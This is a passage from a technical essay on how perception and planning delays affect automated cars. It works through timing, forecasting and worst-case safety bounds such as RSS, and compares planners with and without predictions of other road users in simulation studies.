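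A slow planner alone can also cause a crash. Gog and colleagues simulated a person stepping out from behind a truck 20 m ahead of the car, and gave the planners perfect information about the scene. They tested a fast and a slow version of each of three planners. In the slowest 1 in 100 cycles, the fast versions took 15 to 30 ms and the slow ones 76 to 760 ms. At 16 m/s, only three of the six versions avoided a collision, and those with the shortest running times did best. One of the slow versions reached a delay of 550 ms, during which the car travels 8.8 m of the 20 m.

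### Steering while perception lags

In both delay experiments, the car kept its steering angle and pedals fixed until the next command arrived. DIVA, the system in *Beyond Planning*, instead computes a new command every 50 ms, so it keeps correcting the car between perception results. Its small control network uses the car's latest measurements and the last planned route, shifted to the car's present position.

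DIVA's driving score on 52 difficult Bench2Drive routes hardly changed when its perception was slowed to as little as 5 Hz and delayed by 0.1 s, and the car strayed only slightly further from the middle of its lane. When the same network had to hold each command until the next perception result, its driving collapsed at 5 Hz.

A conventional controller, which steers towards a point on the shifted route and corrects the speed error, also scored nearly as well with slow perception as with fast, so the small network was not essential to this result. The controller's score at full speed was lower than DIVA's, 60 against 69. The robustness therefore seems to come mainly from correcting often with fresh measurements of the car's own motion. DIVA was also trained to handle old data, with its perception delayed by 0.25 or 0.5 s in 30% of the training examples.

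*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* gives a mathematical reason for the difference. A car that holds its last command ignores its newest measurements, so its errors add up. If the car instead follows an old plan using fresh measurements and its controller damps errors, the loss is at most proportional to how much the plan would have changed during the delay.

On a quiet bend, a plan made 0.3 s ago is almost the same as a new one, but it is useless if a child has since run into the road. With 5 Hz perception and a 0.1 s delay, a new object can take up to 0.3 s to affect the plan, compared with 0.15 s at 20 Hz. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.1 m in the extra 0.15 s. Only 4 of the 52 routes in the DIVA test involve emergency braking, so the test mostly measured how well the car follows a path.

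### How slow each camera may run

Engineers have also started from a scene and calculated how slow perception can be. *Suraksha* (2021) found 10 pictures a second sufficient for a car with one camera in the scenarios it covered. In *Zhuyi*, Hsiao, Hari and colleagues (2022) cite this result, but they set out to calculate the rate each camera needs at each moment.

Their method considers one road user at a time. It assumes that the software takes a time l to process each picture, starting with 1 s, and checks whether the car could still avoid a collision. If not, it shortens l by 33 ms and checks again. The reaction time is

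reaction time = l + 5(l − l₀)

Here l₀ is the current processing time, and 5 is the number of frames the software needs to confirm an object. After the reaction time, the car brakes at 4.9 m/s² or more. It may cover at most 90% of the distance to the other road user and must slow to at most 90% of that road user's speed. The camera's minimum frame rate is 1/l for the most urgent road user in its view.

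Suppose a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) processes 30 pictures a second and a stopped vehicle stands 60 m ahead. The car may use 54 m of that distance and needs 41 m to brake, which leaves 13 m, or 0.66 s, to react. Solving for l gives 0.14 s, or about seven pictures a second. If the stopped vehicle is 100 m away, two or three pictures a second are enough.

Hsiao and colleagues tested the method with NVIDIA's driving software in nine simulated scenarios. They ran each scenario at fixed rates from 1 to 30 frames per second to find the lowest rate that avoided a collision. In the hardest scenario, the car is travelling at 40 mph when the vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals a stationary obstacle. The car needed 6 frames per second, and the method's estimates ranged from 6.5 to 11.7. In five of the nine scenarios, less than one frame per second was enough. The three cameras together never needed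 more than 32 frames per second, 36% of the 90 processed at the usual 30 per camera.

The low figures are plausible for vehicles that the car has already seen. In one scenario, the car follows another at 70 mph with a gap of 50 m, and the leader brakes to a stop. The formula for following distance gives a maximum total delay of 1.6 s at that gap if the car brakes as hard as its leader.

The method gives less assurance of safety for people the car has not yet seen. When nobody was in view of the side cameras, its estimate of the rate they needed dropped to one picture a second. A car using that rate at 50 km/h could travel 14 m before its side camera first showed a child coming out between parked vans. Hsiao and colleagues leave hidden and undetected objects to future work.

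The estimates also depend on where each road user will be when the car finishes braking. The researchers knew the paths when they analysed finished simulations, but the method had to use predicted paths when it ran live. Changes in these predictions caused most of the variation in the live estimates.

### Moving old detections to the present

If a computer cannot work faster, software can correct its results for their age. The simplest correction is the one for the car's own motion, which the section on sampling rates applied to lidar scans. DIVA does this for its planned route, and the same steps work for detected objects:

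1. Record the car's position and heading when the camera takes the picture.
2. When the result is ready, calculate how far the car has moved (ΔX forwards and ΔY to the left) and the angle Δψ through which it has turned to the left.
3. Subtract the movement from the object's old position (x, y).
4. Rotate the result by the angle of the turn.

In formulas, the new position is

x′ = cos Δψ · (x − ΔX) + sin Δψ · (y − ΔY)

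y′ = −sin Δψ · (x − ΔX) + cos Δψ · (y − ΔY)

Suppose a picture shows a parked van 20 m ahead and 3 m to the left. In the next 0.3 s, the car travels 4.2 m at 50 km/h and turns 3° to the left. The formulas put the van 16.0 m ahead and 2.1 m to the left. The turn causes most of the sideways change, and its effect is larger for more distant objects.

As with lidar scans, the correction doesn't account for the motion of other objects, and a cyclist crossing at 5 m/s moves 1.5 m in the same 0.3 s. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore treats the car's own motion as manageable and that of other objects as the difficult part.

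### Detecting objects where they will be

Researchers traditionally score a detector by comparing its output with the frame it analysed, however long the analysis took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed a test that, at every new frame, compares the detector's most recent finished output with where the objects are in that frame. A slow detector therefore loses points when objects move during the analysis, even if its boxes were perfect for the frame it analysed.

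The test used street video from two American cities, recorded at 30 frames a second. A detector that scored 38.0 in the traditional test scored 6.2 in the new one. Three software changes raised its score to 17.8.

One way to compensate for the delay was to extrapolate each object's motion to the present. Another was to run a fast tracking program between the slow detector's results, which gave the software more recent positions to extrapolate from.

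The remaining change was better timing, which sometimes means leaving the processor idle. Suppose a detector needs 60 ms and a picture arrives every 33 ms. If the detector starts just as a picture arrives, then when it finishes, the newest picture is 27 ms old and the next is due in 7 ms. Always waiting for the next picture, instead of starting at once, reduces the average age of the picture used for the detector's latest output from 103 ms to 93 ms.

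Li and colleagues also simulated a computer with unlimited processors, and the score rose only to 20.3. More processors let the detector start on every picture, but each result still arrives late. They conclude that perception has to forecast, at least over its own delay. If the planner needs more time to finish, the forecast has to cover that time too.

Gog and colleagues measured how quickly a detection becomes outdated by delaying the output of a perfect pedestrian detector in a simulated car. At 20 m/s, a 35 ms delay was enough to halve the detector's average score. With a 20 ms delay, the median score was perfect at 10 m/s and zero at 40 m/s. At high speeds, fast detectors with modest accuracy outperformed slow, accurate ones. Scoring well requires a close fit between the predicted and actual boxes around the pedestrian, so a score of zero does not mean that the car would miss the pedestrian.

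Later detectors learn to forecast during training. StreamYOLO (2022) receives the current and previous frames and learns to draw boxes where objects will be in the next frame. The boxes are up to date if the computation takes less than one frame interval. *DaDe* (2022) points out that when the computer is busy and the detector takes longer, the boxes are late again because the forecast still reaches only one frame ahead. DaDe therefore adapts its forecast to the delay. *Bend the Clock* (2026) applies the idea to event cameras, with a detector that predicts where objects will be when its computation ends.

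All these scores come from recorded or simulated scenes in which the detector's output does not control the car, so they do not measure how many collisions the forecasts would prevent.

### Sharper pictures only where they matter

A network can also save time by processing smaller images, because its computation grows with the number of pixels. Weng and Yun trained one network to run at both full resolution and three-quarters of the width and height, which leaves 56% of the pixels. At the lower resolution it stayed in its lane about as well but ran more red lights, because a distant traffic light covers few pixels.

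They then let the network switch between small images, which it used by default, and full-resolution ones. It changed to full resolution when the car came within 5 m of a traffic light and changed back once the car was more than 15 m away. The table shows the results of 12 runs per strategy, with delays the researchers set in the simulator.

| Strategy | Delay | Runs with a collision | Red lights run |
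|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures | 50 ms | 2 | 42 |
| Full pictures | 100 ms | 1 | 14 |
| Switching | 50 or 100 ms | 0 | 15 |
| Small pictures | 100 ms | 3 | 43 |
| Full pictures | 150 ms | 7 | 18 |
| Switching | 100 or 150 ms | 0 | 17 |

The switching network ran about as few red lights as the one with full pictures, and had no collisions. The difference in red lights is large, but the difference in collisions is convincing only at the longer delays, where the network with full pictures had seven.

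The simulator told the network when a traffic light was near. A real car could get this information from a map, as Weng and Yun suggest, but it would have to switch earlier, because a car with a delay of 0.1 s that brakes at 7 m/s² can stop within 5 m only from below 28 km/h. A map also doesn't show pedestrians, so this method saves time only where what the car will need to detect is known in advance.

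### A slow model beside a fast one

The largest models are far too slow to drive by themselves. *DrivingBench* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose AI models drove a real Toyota Corolla, which kept moving while they worked out their next command. The quickest, OpenAI's Astra, took a median of 4.9 s to issue a motion command, and the car moved about 4 m between when the model's last picture was taken and when its command took effect. At 50 km/h a car travels 68 m in 4.9 s. Anthropic's Fable took 22.2 s and let each command run out, so the car kept stopping. This made steering slower. The wheels took a median of 4.0 s to complete most of a steering change from standstill, compared with 1.9 s when the car was rolling.

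Models built for driving are faster but can still be too slow. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, a leading model called SimLingo collided on 80 to 90% of simulated routes when it had less time per command than it needed. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes software that runs SimLingo on only about 29% of steps. On the others, a feedback controller uses current measurements to follow the model's last instructions. This lowered the median delay by 80%, but the average fell only from 539 to 281 ms because steps that run the large model are still slow. With another model, AutoMoT, the median fell from 171 to 107 ms while the average rose from 139 to 155 ms.

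In these arrangements the slow model contributes only old instructions between its updates. *ETA* (2025) instead combines a large and a small model, and reports the best results on Bench2Drive at a much lower delay than earlier methods. SWIFT also runs two models at once, each on its own processor. The large one, a video model with two billion parameters, processes the history from all the cameras once a second. Each update takes 0.94 s on Bench2Drive, including the transfer between the processors. The small one makes a driving decision in 0.11 s from the newest images and the large model's latest result.

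The large model's result has to remain useful until the next one replaces it. Suppose the large model starts with a picture taken at time 0. Its result is ready at 0.94 s. The next update starts at 1.0 s and is ready at 1.94 s, so the small model still relies on the first result just before then. The large model must therefore look ahead by at least

forecast span ≥ update interval + computing time = 1.0 s + 0.94 s = 1.94 s

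Wang and colleagues trained the model to predict the next 2 s of video. The computing time must also stay below the update interval, or updates will pile up.

They tested the rule on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded drives. An update takes 0.76 s there, so under the rule the forecast should span 1.76 s. The table gives the scores for three forecast spans, by the age of the large model's result.

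| Forecast span in training | Score when the result is 1.0 s old | Score when the result is 1.5 s old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 89.9 | 89.2 |
| 2 s | 90.7 | 90.9 |
| 4 s | 90.2 | 89.7 |

The differences are small, but they fit the rule. Forecasting too short a span did the most harm when the result was oldest, and forecasting further than necessary did not help.

SWIFT needed fresh images as well as the forecast. Withholding the newest images from the small model lowered the Bench2Drive score by 10.8 points and cut success in emergency-braking scenes from 88% to 62%. A version retrained without the large model's result scored 87.9 on NAVSIM, down from 90.7. Waiting for the large model at every decision would be much worse, because the wait would be nearly a second, and the score in the delay test was 11.3 with a delay that long. SWIFT needs two data-centre processors, and the car has to stand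 still briefly before setting off while the large model collects its history. All of SWIFT's closed-loop tests took place in simulation.

Every way of correcting for delay involves a forecast over the length of the delay. Shifting a detection by the car's own motion assumes that the object stands still, and extrapolation assumes that it keeps its speed. For the accelerating pedestrian in the first section, the error from extrapolation is negligible after 0.1 s but reaches 1.9 m after 1.94 s. A car with a short delay can therefore manage with extrapolation, while one that relies on a result almost two seconds old has to anticipate what people will do. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* adds that a network can learn to extrapolate whatever is predictable during the delay, but training cannot give it information about an event that began after its last image.

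## The case for reacting without predicting, and its limits

The idea that a machine should react to its surroundings without predicting them is older than automated cars and has defenders in robotics and psychology.

### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the case for robots that react without predicting in the essay *Intelligence without Representation*. He wanted to start with simple but complete machines, such as robotic insects, that sense and move in the real world from the beginning, rather than assemble human-level intelligence from separate parts such as vision and language. *Brooks* (2003), a set of University at Buffalo notes on the essay, gives the slogan as "Use the world as its own model". A robot built this way keeps checking its surroundings and stores little about them.

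A stored model can be wrong or out of date, while a new sensor reading shows what is there now. The Tempe crash supports Brooks on this point, because extrapolating the woman's measured positions would have worked better than Uber's forecasts, which depended on how the software classified her.

A robotic insect can also do without prediction. If it walks at 0.3 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s², it stops in 0.1 s and 1.5 cm, so very little around it can change in that time. The nearest equivalent on the road is the "reactive path" on Yu and colleagues' shuttles, which brakes without predicting what other road users will do.

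### Braking by the growth of an image

In 1976 the psychologist David Lee proposed that drivers could brake by a similarly direct method, using the growth of an approaching object's image (described in the section on reaction times). An object of width W at distance d fills an angle of about W/d, which grows at a rate of about Wv/d² when the closing speed is v. Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives d/v, the time to collision, so the driver doesn't need to know the object's size, distance or speed. If the car ahead is 100 pixels wide in a camera image and widening by 20 pixels a second, the time to collision is 5 s.

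The same quantity can guide the braking. While a car brakes at a constant deceleration b, the time to collision with a stationary object falls by

1 − b·d/v²

seconds every second. Stopping within the distance d takes a deceleration of at least v²/(2d), and at exactly that deceleration the expression equals one half. The driver is therefore braking hard enough as long as the time to collision falls by no more than half a second per second. Suppose a driver doing 50 km/h is 30 m from a stopped car. At 2 m/s², the time to collision falls by 0.69 s per second, which means that the braking is too weak. At 4 m/s² it falls by 0.38 s per second, and the car stops with about 6 m to spare.

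Lee, Davies and colleagues (1993), in *Visual Control of Velocity of Approach by Pigeons When Landing*, report that the test drivers in the 1976 analysis kept this rate at about 0.425. The researchers also analysed films of pigeons flying 3.3 m to a perch and found that the birds held the rate nearly constant at about 0.8, even with one eye covered. A rate above one half means the birds were still moving when their feet touched the perch, as a landing bird should be.

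Researchers disagree about whether people brake this way. In *A Test of the Tau-Dot Hypothesis of Braking Control* (2006), drivers of instrumented cars had to stop as close as possible to a target. The data gave Lee's rule little support and were more consistent with drivers judging the necessary deceleration directly. That method also works from present measurements, so the dispute does not weaken the case for reacting.

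Both methods suit a stationary object, such as a perch. For a moving object, the ratio d/v is a form of extrapolation, and its rate of change depends on acceleration, which takes longer to measure. If a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, the driver can judge from the growth of the pedestrian's image when the car will draw level, but not whether the pedestrian is about to step out.

### Driving as tracking and physics

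Jim Keller, the chip designer who had led the development of Tesla's self-driving computer, defended a similar view of driving in a 2020 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Electrek reports that he was confident Tesla's approach would succeed. In the interview he suggested treating cars as "ballistic things" that follow tracks and change speed and direction with some probability, on roads that a computer can map thoroughly in advance. He considered inattention the main safety problem, and a computer's attention does not lapse.

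Fridman objected that a driver needs theories about other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Keller accepted that if driving depends on explaining why someone cut in, the systems of the time could not do it. But he doubted that driving depends on such explanations, because people mostly repeat a large number of familiar patterns.

This is an argument against reasoning about motives, but it is compatible with prediction. A track that includes probable changes of speed and direction is a forecast, and a computer that has learned people's usual patterns uses them to predict behaviour. Braking time is a difficulty for the stricter claim that a car needs only information about the present and a fast enough sensing and control loop.

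### States with no way out

At 50 km/h on a dry road, a car takes 2 s to brake to a stop, however fast its control loop runs. Whether it is safe to keep that speed therefore depends on what happens on the road during those 2 s.

Roboticists describe a vehicle by its state, which includes both its position and its speed. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, defines that region as the set of states from which a collision will happen whatever the vehicle does. For example, a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 m away is in this region because it can't stop or turn in time.

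For a wall too wide to steer around, the region contains every state in which the wall is closer than the car's stopping distance. At walking pace the region barely extends beyond the wall, so a slow robot can do without planning ahead. LaValle notes that for more complicated vehicles and surroundings there is no practical way to compute the region exactly.

Other road users make the problem harder. Fraichard and Asama, who defined these states in *Inevitable collision states* (2004), included moving obstacles, so whether a car is in such a state depends on where the obstacles go next. At a given position and speed, a car may be safe if a child stays on the pavement but unable to avoid a collision if the child runs. No sensor can detect which will happen before the child moves, and by then the car may already be too close to stop.

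Thierry Fraichard, of the French research institute Inria, concludes that a vehicle has to reason about the future "over an appropriate time horizon". With an accurate model of the future, he and his colleagues could design motion that never leads to a collision, but no such model exists for real traffic.

### A pedestrian at the kerb

A simple case shows how much a faster reaction helps and when it stops helping. A pedestrian stands 1 m to the side of the car's path and may start walking towards it at 1.4 m/s at any moment, entering the path t = 0.71 s after the first step. When the pedestrian starts, the car is a distance D away and travelling at speed v.

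The car can avoid hitting the pedestrian with its front in two ways. It can keep going and pass first, if

D ≤ vt

or it can stop in time, if

D ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)

If the stopping distance is longer than vt, there is a stretch of road where the car is too far away to pass first and too close to stop. That stretch disappears when vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ vt. Dividing by v and rearranging gives

v ≤ 2a(t − τ)

The table shows this speed limit for a deceleration of 7 m/s² and includes cases where a child runs at 3 m/s, starting 1 m or 3 m from the car's path.

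| Total delay | Walker, 1 m away | Running child, 1 m away | Running child, 3 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 21 km/h | 2 km/h | 35 km/h |
| 0.1 s | 31 km/h | 12 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 0 | 36 km/h | 17 km/h | 50 km/h |

The calculation favours the car. It assumes that the pedestrian is in full view, that the car recognises the first step without waiting for more pictures, and that either the brakes reach full force at once or τ includes their build-up. It also assumes that the car doesn't swerve. The formula ignores the car's length, so a pedestrian could still walk into its side.

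Fast sensing helps more here than in the earlier examples. Each tenth of a second of delay lowers the car's maximum safe speed by 5 km/h, twice as much as when stopping for a stationary obstacle, and cutting the delay from 0.3 to 0.1 s raises that speed by half. But even a car with no delay has to stay below 36 km/h. Passing farther from the walker helps more than reacting faster. If the walker is 3 m from the car's path instead of 1 m, the maximum safe speed is above 90 km/h even with a delay of 0.3 s.

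*Autonomes Fahren*, a book on automated driving, presents a stricter version in which the car must be at rest before the pedestrian reaches its path. The braking time v/a then has to fit into t − τ, which halves the limit to a(t − τ). With 3 m between the car and the kerb, a human driver who reacts in 1 s and brakes at 5 m/s² may drive at 20 km/h, while an automated car that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s² may drive at about 40 km/h. The book suggests that where automated vehicles drive slowly, human drivers should perhaps drive even more slowly.

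Drivers routinely pass pedestrians at the kerb at 50 km/h. If a car at that speed has a delay of 0.3 s and a pedestrian is standing 1 m from its path, it cannot avoid a frontal collision if the pedestrian sets off when the car is between 17.9 and 9.9 m away, a stretch it crosses in 0.58 s. With no delay, the stretch shrinks to 3.9 m. Removing the delay therefore roughly halves the time during which the pedestrian could cause a crash by stepping out, but for the remaining 0.28 s the car still relies on the pedestrian staying put.

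That is an assumption about behaviour, whether or not the software contains a forecast. The car must also act on it early. To slow to 21 km/h in time while braking gently at 3 m/s², it must begin slowing about 31 m before the pedestrian, more than 2 s before it would have drawn level with them.

The belief that people at the kerb will wait is nearly always right. A car that doesn't forecast behaviour has to treat them all alike, so it can either pass everyone at 50 km/h and sometimes be wrong, or slow to 21 km/h for everyone. A good forecast would let it slow down for a child watching a ball and keep its speed past people at a bus stop.

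### Bounds instead of forecasts

Worst-case bounds are a middle ground between pure reaction and forecasting. The car assumes a limit on what others might do and only has to keep enough distance to cope with anything within that limit.

The best-known set of bounds is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Mobileye proposed in 2017. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the legal duty to take reasonable care. They turn it into common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and being careful where visibility is limited, and then into formulas. The safe following distance is

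d_min = v_r·τ + ½·a_acc·τ² + (v_r + a_acc·τ)² / (2·a_min) − v_f² / (2·a_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the car in front, and τ the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may still be accelerating, by at most a_acc. It then brakes at a_min or harder. The front car brakes at a_max at most.

This is the gap formula from the section on stopping distance, with an allowance for the speed the rear car may gain while it responds.

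The proof is short. If the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both have stopped, and the formula keeps it above zero in both cases. When the gap becomes shorter than d_min, the rear car must brake until the gap is safe again. If it does, and the front car never brakes harder than a_max or drives backwards, the rear car never hits the front car.

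The table gives the distance for two cars at 50 km/h.

| Assumptions | Gap with a 0.3 s response | Gap with a 10 ms response |
|---|---|---|
| Both brake at 7 m/s², no acceleration | 4.2 m | 0.1 m |
| Rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 7 m/s², front car brakes at 9 m/s² | 8.5 m | 3.2 m |
| The same, but the rear car brakes at only 5 m/s² on a wet patch | 14.5 m | 8.8 m |
| As in the second row, but the front car stops instantly | 19.3 m | 14.0 m |

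A faster response shortens the gap by 4 to 6 m in every row, but different braking assumptions change it by up to 15 m.

Bounds on other vehicles' behaviour have much of the appeal of pure reaction. The car needs only the present positions and speeds of other vehicles, which fast sensors supply. It can work out a safe response to each vehicle separately and then follow the strictest one. Engineers can check the arithmetic once and for all, which they cannot do with a neural network that forecasts behaviour.

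### How caution grows

The more possible movements a car allows for, the fewer safe paths it has. Fraichard describes the extreme case, in which the software gives every obstacle a *reachable set* of all the positions it could occupy at each future moment. A plan that avoids all these sets is safe whatever the obstacles do. But a car that can accelerate at 7 m/s² in any direction may be 3.5 m from its extrapolated position after 1 s, which is about the width of a lane, and 14 m away after 2 s. Before a car at 50 km/h could stop, the reachable sets of its neighbours would cover the road around it. Fraichard notes that the sets grow until no safe path is left.

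Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same point with a car surrounded by others on a motorway. Any of the others could swerve into it, and it could rule that out only by staying off the road. *Motion Safety with People* (Fraichard, 2015) concludes that nobody can guarantee that robots sharing space with people will never be in a collision.

Researchers have therefore looked for weaker guarantees that a vehicle can keep. One is *passive safety*, which means that if a collision happens, the vehicle has already stopped. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved with a computer theorem prover that a broad class of control programs achieves this. They assumed only a top speed for everything that moves.

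Even the rule from *Autonomes Fahren* that the car must be at rest before anyone can reach it can require very low speeds. If a child 1 m away could run at 3 m/s, a car with a delay of 0.3 s would have to drive at less than 1 km/h, and a car with no delay at most at 8 km/h.

Passive safety also permits bad decisions, such as stopping in the middle of a junction in front of a lorry that cannot stop in time. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved a "friendly" version, in which the vehicle leaves others enough room to avoid it. To do so, they had to assume how hard the others can brake and how quickly they respond.

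A robot that plans with reachable sets can still move if it always has a safe way to stop. Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments*, calculate in advance all the places a robot might reach while following each possible plan, allowing for errors in how it follows the plan. Every plan ends with braking to a stop, so if the robot cannot find a new safe plan in time, it brakes as the previous one specified. The method worked in thousands of simulations and on two real vehicles, a Segway and a small electric car.

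Vaskov and colleagues' guarantee covers only collisions in which the robot is at fault, and by their definition a stationary robot is never at fault. The guarantee also depends on a prediction that contains every obstacle in range at every moment of the plan, and they leave making such predictions to others. Wider predictions are more likely to be right, but they leave the robot less room to move.

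Software can also learn from data the range of movements drivers actually make. Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees*, consider a single assumed path for each vehicle too optimistic and full reachable sets typically too cautious. They took more than 140,000 three-second segments of driving from an American motorway and found that 17 typical paths, each with a margin around it, covered them all. A neural network then marks which of the 17 are possible in a given situation, and the planner avoids those.

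In the largest test, the network ruled out the path a driver actually took in 0.016% of cases. Chen and colleagues calculated with 99% confidence that the true rate was below 0.039%, as long as new situations resemble the recorded ones. They do not consider this good enough for real cars yet, although an unexpected manoeuvre rarely leads to a crash. The network predicts behaviour as a set of possibilities instead of a single best guess.

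### A bound is also a belief about people

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are assumptions about other drivers. If the car in front brakes harder than a_max, the proof fails and the cars may collide. A higher a_max makes this rarer but makes the car drive more timidly. If a_max were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. The researchers want regulators to set the limits so that everyone knows what human and automated drivers may assume.

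The choice of values greatly affects the required gap. Suppose a car has 1 s to respond, may accelerate at 3.5 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at only 4 m/s² behind a leader that brakes at 8 m/s². At 50 km/h it needs a gap of 41 m. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* argues that the values may need adjusting, noting that German drivers customarily keep a distance in metres of half their speed in km/h, or 25 m in this case. If the car never accelerated while responding, 26 m would be enough. Intel considers this option for a car that isn't planning to speed up, but warns that a car can also gain speed unintentionally, for example when driving downhill.

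In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined how RSS performs when the state of the vehicle, the shape of the road and the environment vary. Allowing for the worst case can greatly restrict what the car may do, and in some situations safety cannot be guaranteed at all. Weast worked for Intel, then Mobileye's owner, so the criticism came partly from an insider.

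Defenders of bounds can answer that a bound is a much weaker claim than a forecast. It is easier to be sure that no car brakes harder than 9 m/s² than to know whether a particular car will brake in the next 2 s. The bound also applies to every driver, so the automated car doesn't have to infer anyone's intentions.

This answer works well for following another car, where the limit set by the tyres is close to what drivers sometimes do. It works less well at the kerb, where anyone may step out at any moment. Allowing for that limits the car to 21 km/h near a walker and 2 km/h near a running child. To drive faster, the car has to treat stepping out as unreasonable, which is a judgement about what people do. RSS makes a similar judgement about oncoming cars, because its safe distance assumes that the other driver will also brake after a response time. Mobileye describes the policy as focusing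 on "what is likely to happen" instead of every possible scenario.

### Merging and giving way

Merging is the hardest case for a car that only reacts or only applies bounds, because the car's own movement changes what other people do. When the car is following or stopping, their behaviour is outside its control.

Suppose a car is merging into a lane where traffic moves at 50 km/h, without forcing anyone to slow down. By the RSS formula, with the assumptions in the second row of the table, it needs a gap of 8.5 m to the car ahead. The driver behind may take 1 s to respond, so the gap to that car has to be 22 m. With the merging car's own length of 4.5 m, the space must be about 35 m long. If the merging car responded in 10 ms, the space would still have to be 30 m long. Better sensors on the merging car cannot shorten the rear gap, because that gap depends on the reaction time of the driver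 behind.

If drivers in that lane keep 21 m apart, a time headway of 1.5 s, such a space never appears. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it over-cautious to wait for a gap where merging affects nobody, because the car would block traffic. In practice the car signals, moves towards the lane, and relies on another driver slowing down. A driver who slows by 10 km/h opens the missing 14 m in about 5 s, and the merging car depends on that driver continuing to cooperate during that time.

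A supporter of reacting could say that the car needs no forecast here either, because it can edge over, watch whether the other driver makes room, and pull back if not. Keller told Fridman that cutting into traffic takes some aggression, but that the calculation is surprisingly simple. A fast loop makes this safer because the car notices a refusal sooner. But edging over only makes sense if the car expects that others will probably respond, and it has to choose which driver to try and how far to go before seeing any response.

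Liu, Zeng and colleagues, most of them at Uber's self-driving unit, argue in *Deep Structured Reactive Planning* (2021) that forecasts fail here too if the software makes them before it plans. The forecasts then show the cars in the next lane continuing whatever the automated car does, so it finds the lane full and never merges. Their planner estimates how other drivers would probably respond to each path the car could take. It weighs the risk of collision and the effect on other drivers as well as the car's own progress, which discourages it from forcing its way in. They call the planner "reactive" because it predicts other drivers' reactions, which is nearly the opposite of what the word means in Brooks's approach. In simulated merges and turns, it completed more manoeuvres than a version that ignored those reactions, with no more collisions.

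This is why developers such as Zoox's Kai Wang treat forecasting as a core part of driving, even though their systems update many times a second. Frequent updates let the car drop a forecast soon after it turns out to be wrong, but they don't show, when the car starts to merge, whether the driver behind will make room.

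## Experiments on what prediction adds to driving

In a simulator, researchers can directly test how much forecasts matter by giving the same planner better forecasts, worse forecasts, or none, and comparing how it drives.

Most of these tests use nuPlan, a simulator built from about 1,300 hours of real driving in four cities. Each simulated drive lasts 15 s and advances in steps of 0.1 s (*Plan-R1*, 2025). At each step the planner receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users and can issue a new path. The other road users either replay their recorded movements or, in "reactive" mode, follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. The planner is scored from 0 to 100 on progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and staying well clear of collisions. If the car is at fault in a collision, the score is zero.

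### Five planners, with and without the future

In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) ran five planners with their usual forecasts, with the true future movements of the ten nearest road users, and with no forecasts.

One of the five, PDM-Closed, uses hand-written rules. It combines five target speeds with three sideways positions to get 15 candidate paths along its lane. It assumes that all other road users will keep a constant velocity, simulates each candidate, and picks the one that scores best on a formula close to nuPlan's.

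The other four planners use neural networks. GameFormer forecasts the paths of the car and its neighbours together and revises each path in response to the others. DIPP adjusts a network's first plan to fit the forecasts. Another planner combines these two approaches. DTPP builds a tree of possible plans and forecasts how others would respond to each branch.

The common scenarios in the table are the 1,118 in Val14, a standard nuPlan test set, run here with replayed traffic. The hard ones are 80 scenarios from the interPlan set, run with reactive traffic. They include jaywalkers, badly parked vehicles and lane changes in dense traffic.

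| Planner | Common: usual forecast | Common: true future | Common: none | Hard: usual forecast | Hard: true future | Hard: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 93.8 | 41.1 | 41.9 | not possible | 30.6 |
| DTPP | 64.5 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| GameFormer | 35.0 | 33.9 | 30.2 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| GameFormer + DIPP | 79.8 | 81.0 | 58.1 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 13.2 |
| DIPP | 73.4 | 74.2 | 49.6 | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |

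Every planner did worse without forecasts, and PDM-Closed lost more than half its score on the common scenarios. But giving PDM-Closed the true future raised its score by only one point over a constant-velocity forecast. The true future raised the four learned planners' scores by at most 1.2 points on the common scenarios and lowered all four on the hard ones. In one scene, DTPP hit a pedestrian when given the pedestrian's actual path but avoided the pedestrian when using its own inaccurate forecast.

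PDM-Closed has no result with the true future as its forecast in reactive traffic, because it fixes that forecast before it chooses a path, and the other cars' movements depend on the path.

Distelzweig and colleagues suspected that the planners were choosing from poor options, so they extended PDM-Closed with paths into the other lanes along its route. With 60 candidates, its score on the hard scenarios rose from 41.9 to 63.7 without better forecasts, while its score on the common ones fell by about a point. With 60 candidates but no new lanes, it scored only 43.0. Part of the improvement comes from interPlan's scoring, which counts the lane changes needed to reach the goal, because the original PDM-Closed never considers changing lanes.

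### What the planner sees when it has no forecast

Distelzweig and colleagues removed the forecasts by setting every future position to zero, which left the planner with no usable information about where anyone would be, even a tenth of a second later. A car that relied on fast sensing would at least have everyone's current position. The experiment did not include a planner for such a car, so the large loss without forecasts is weaker evidence against sensing only the present than it looks.

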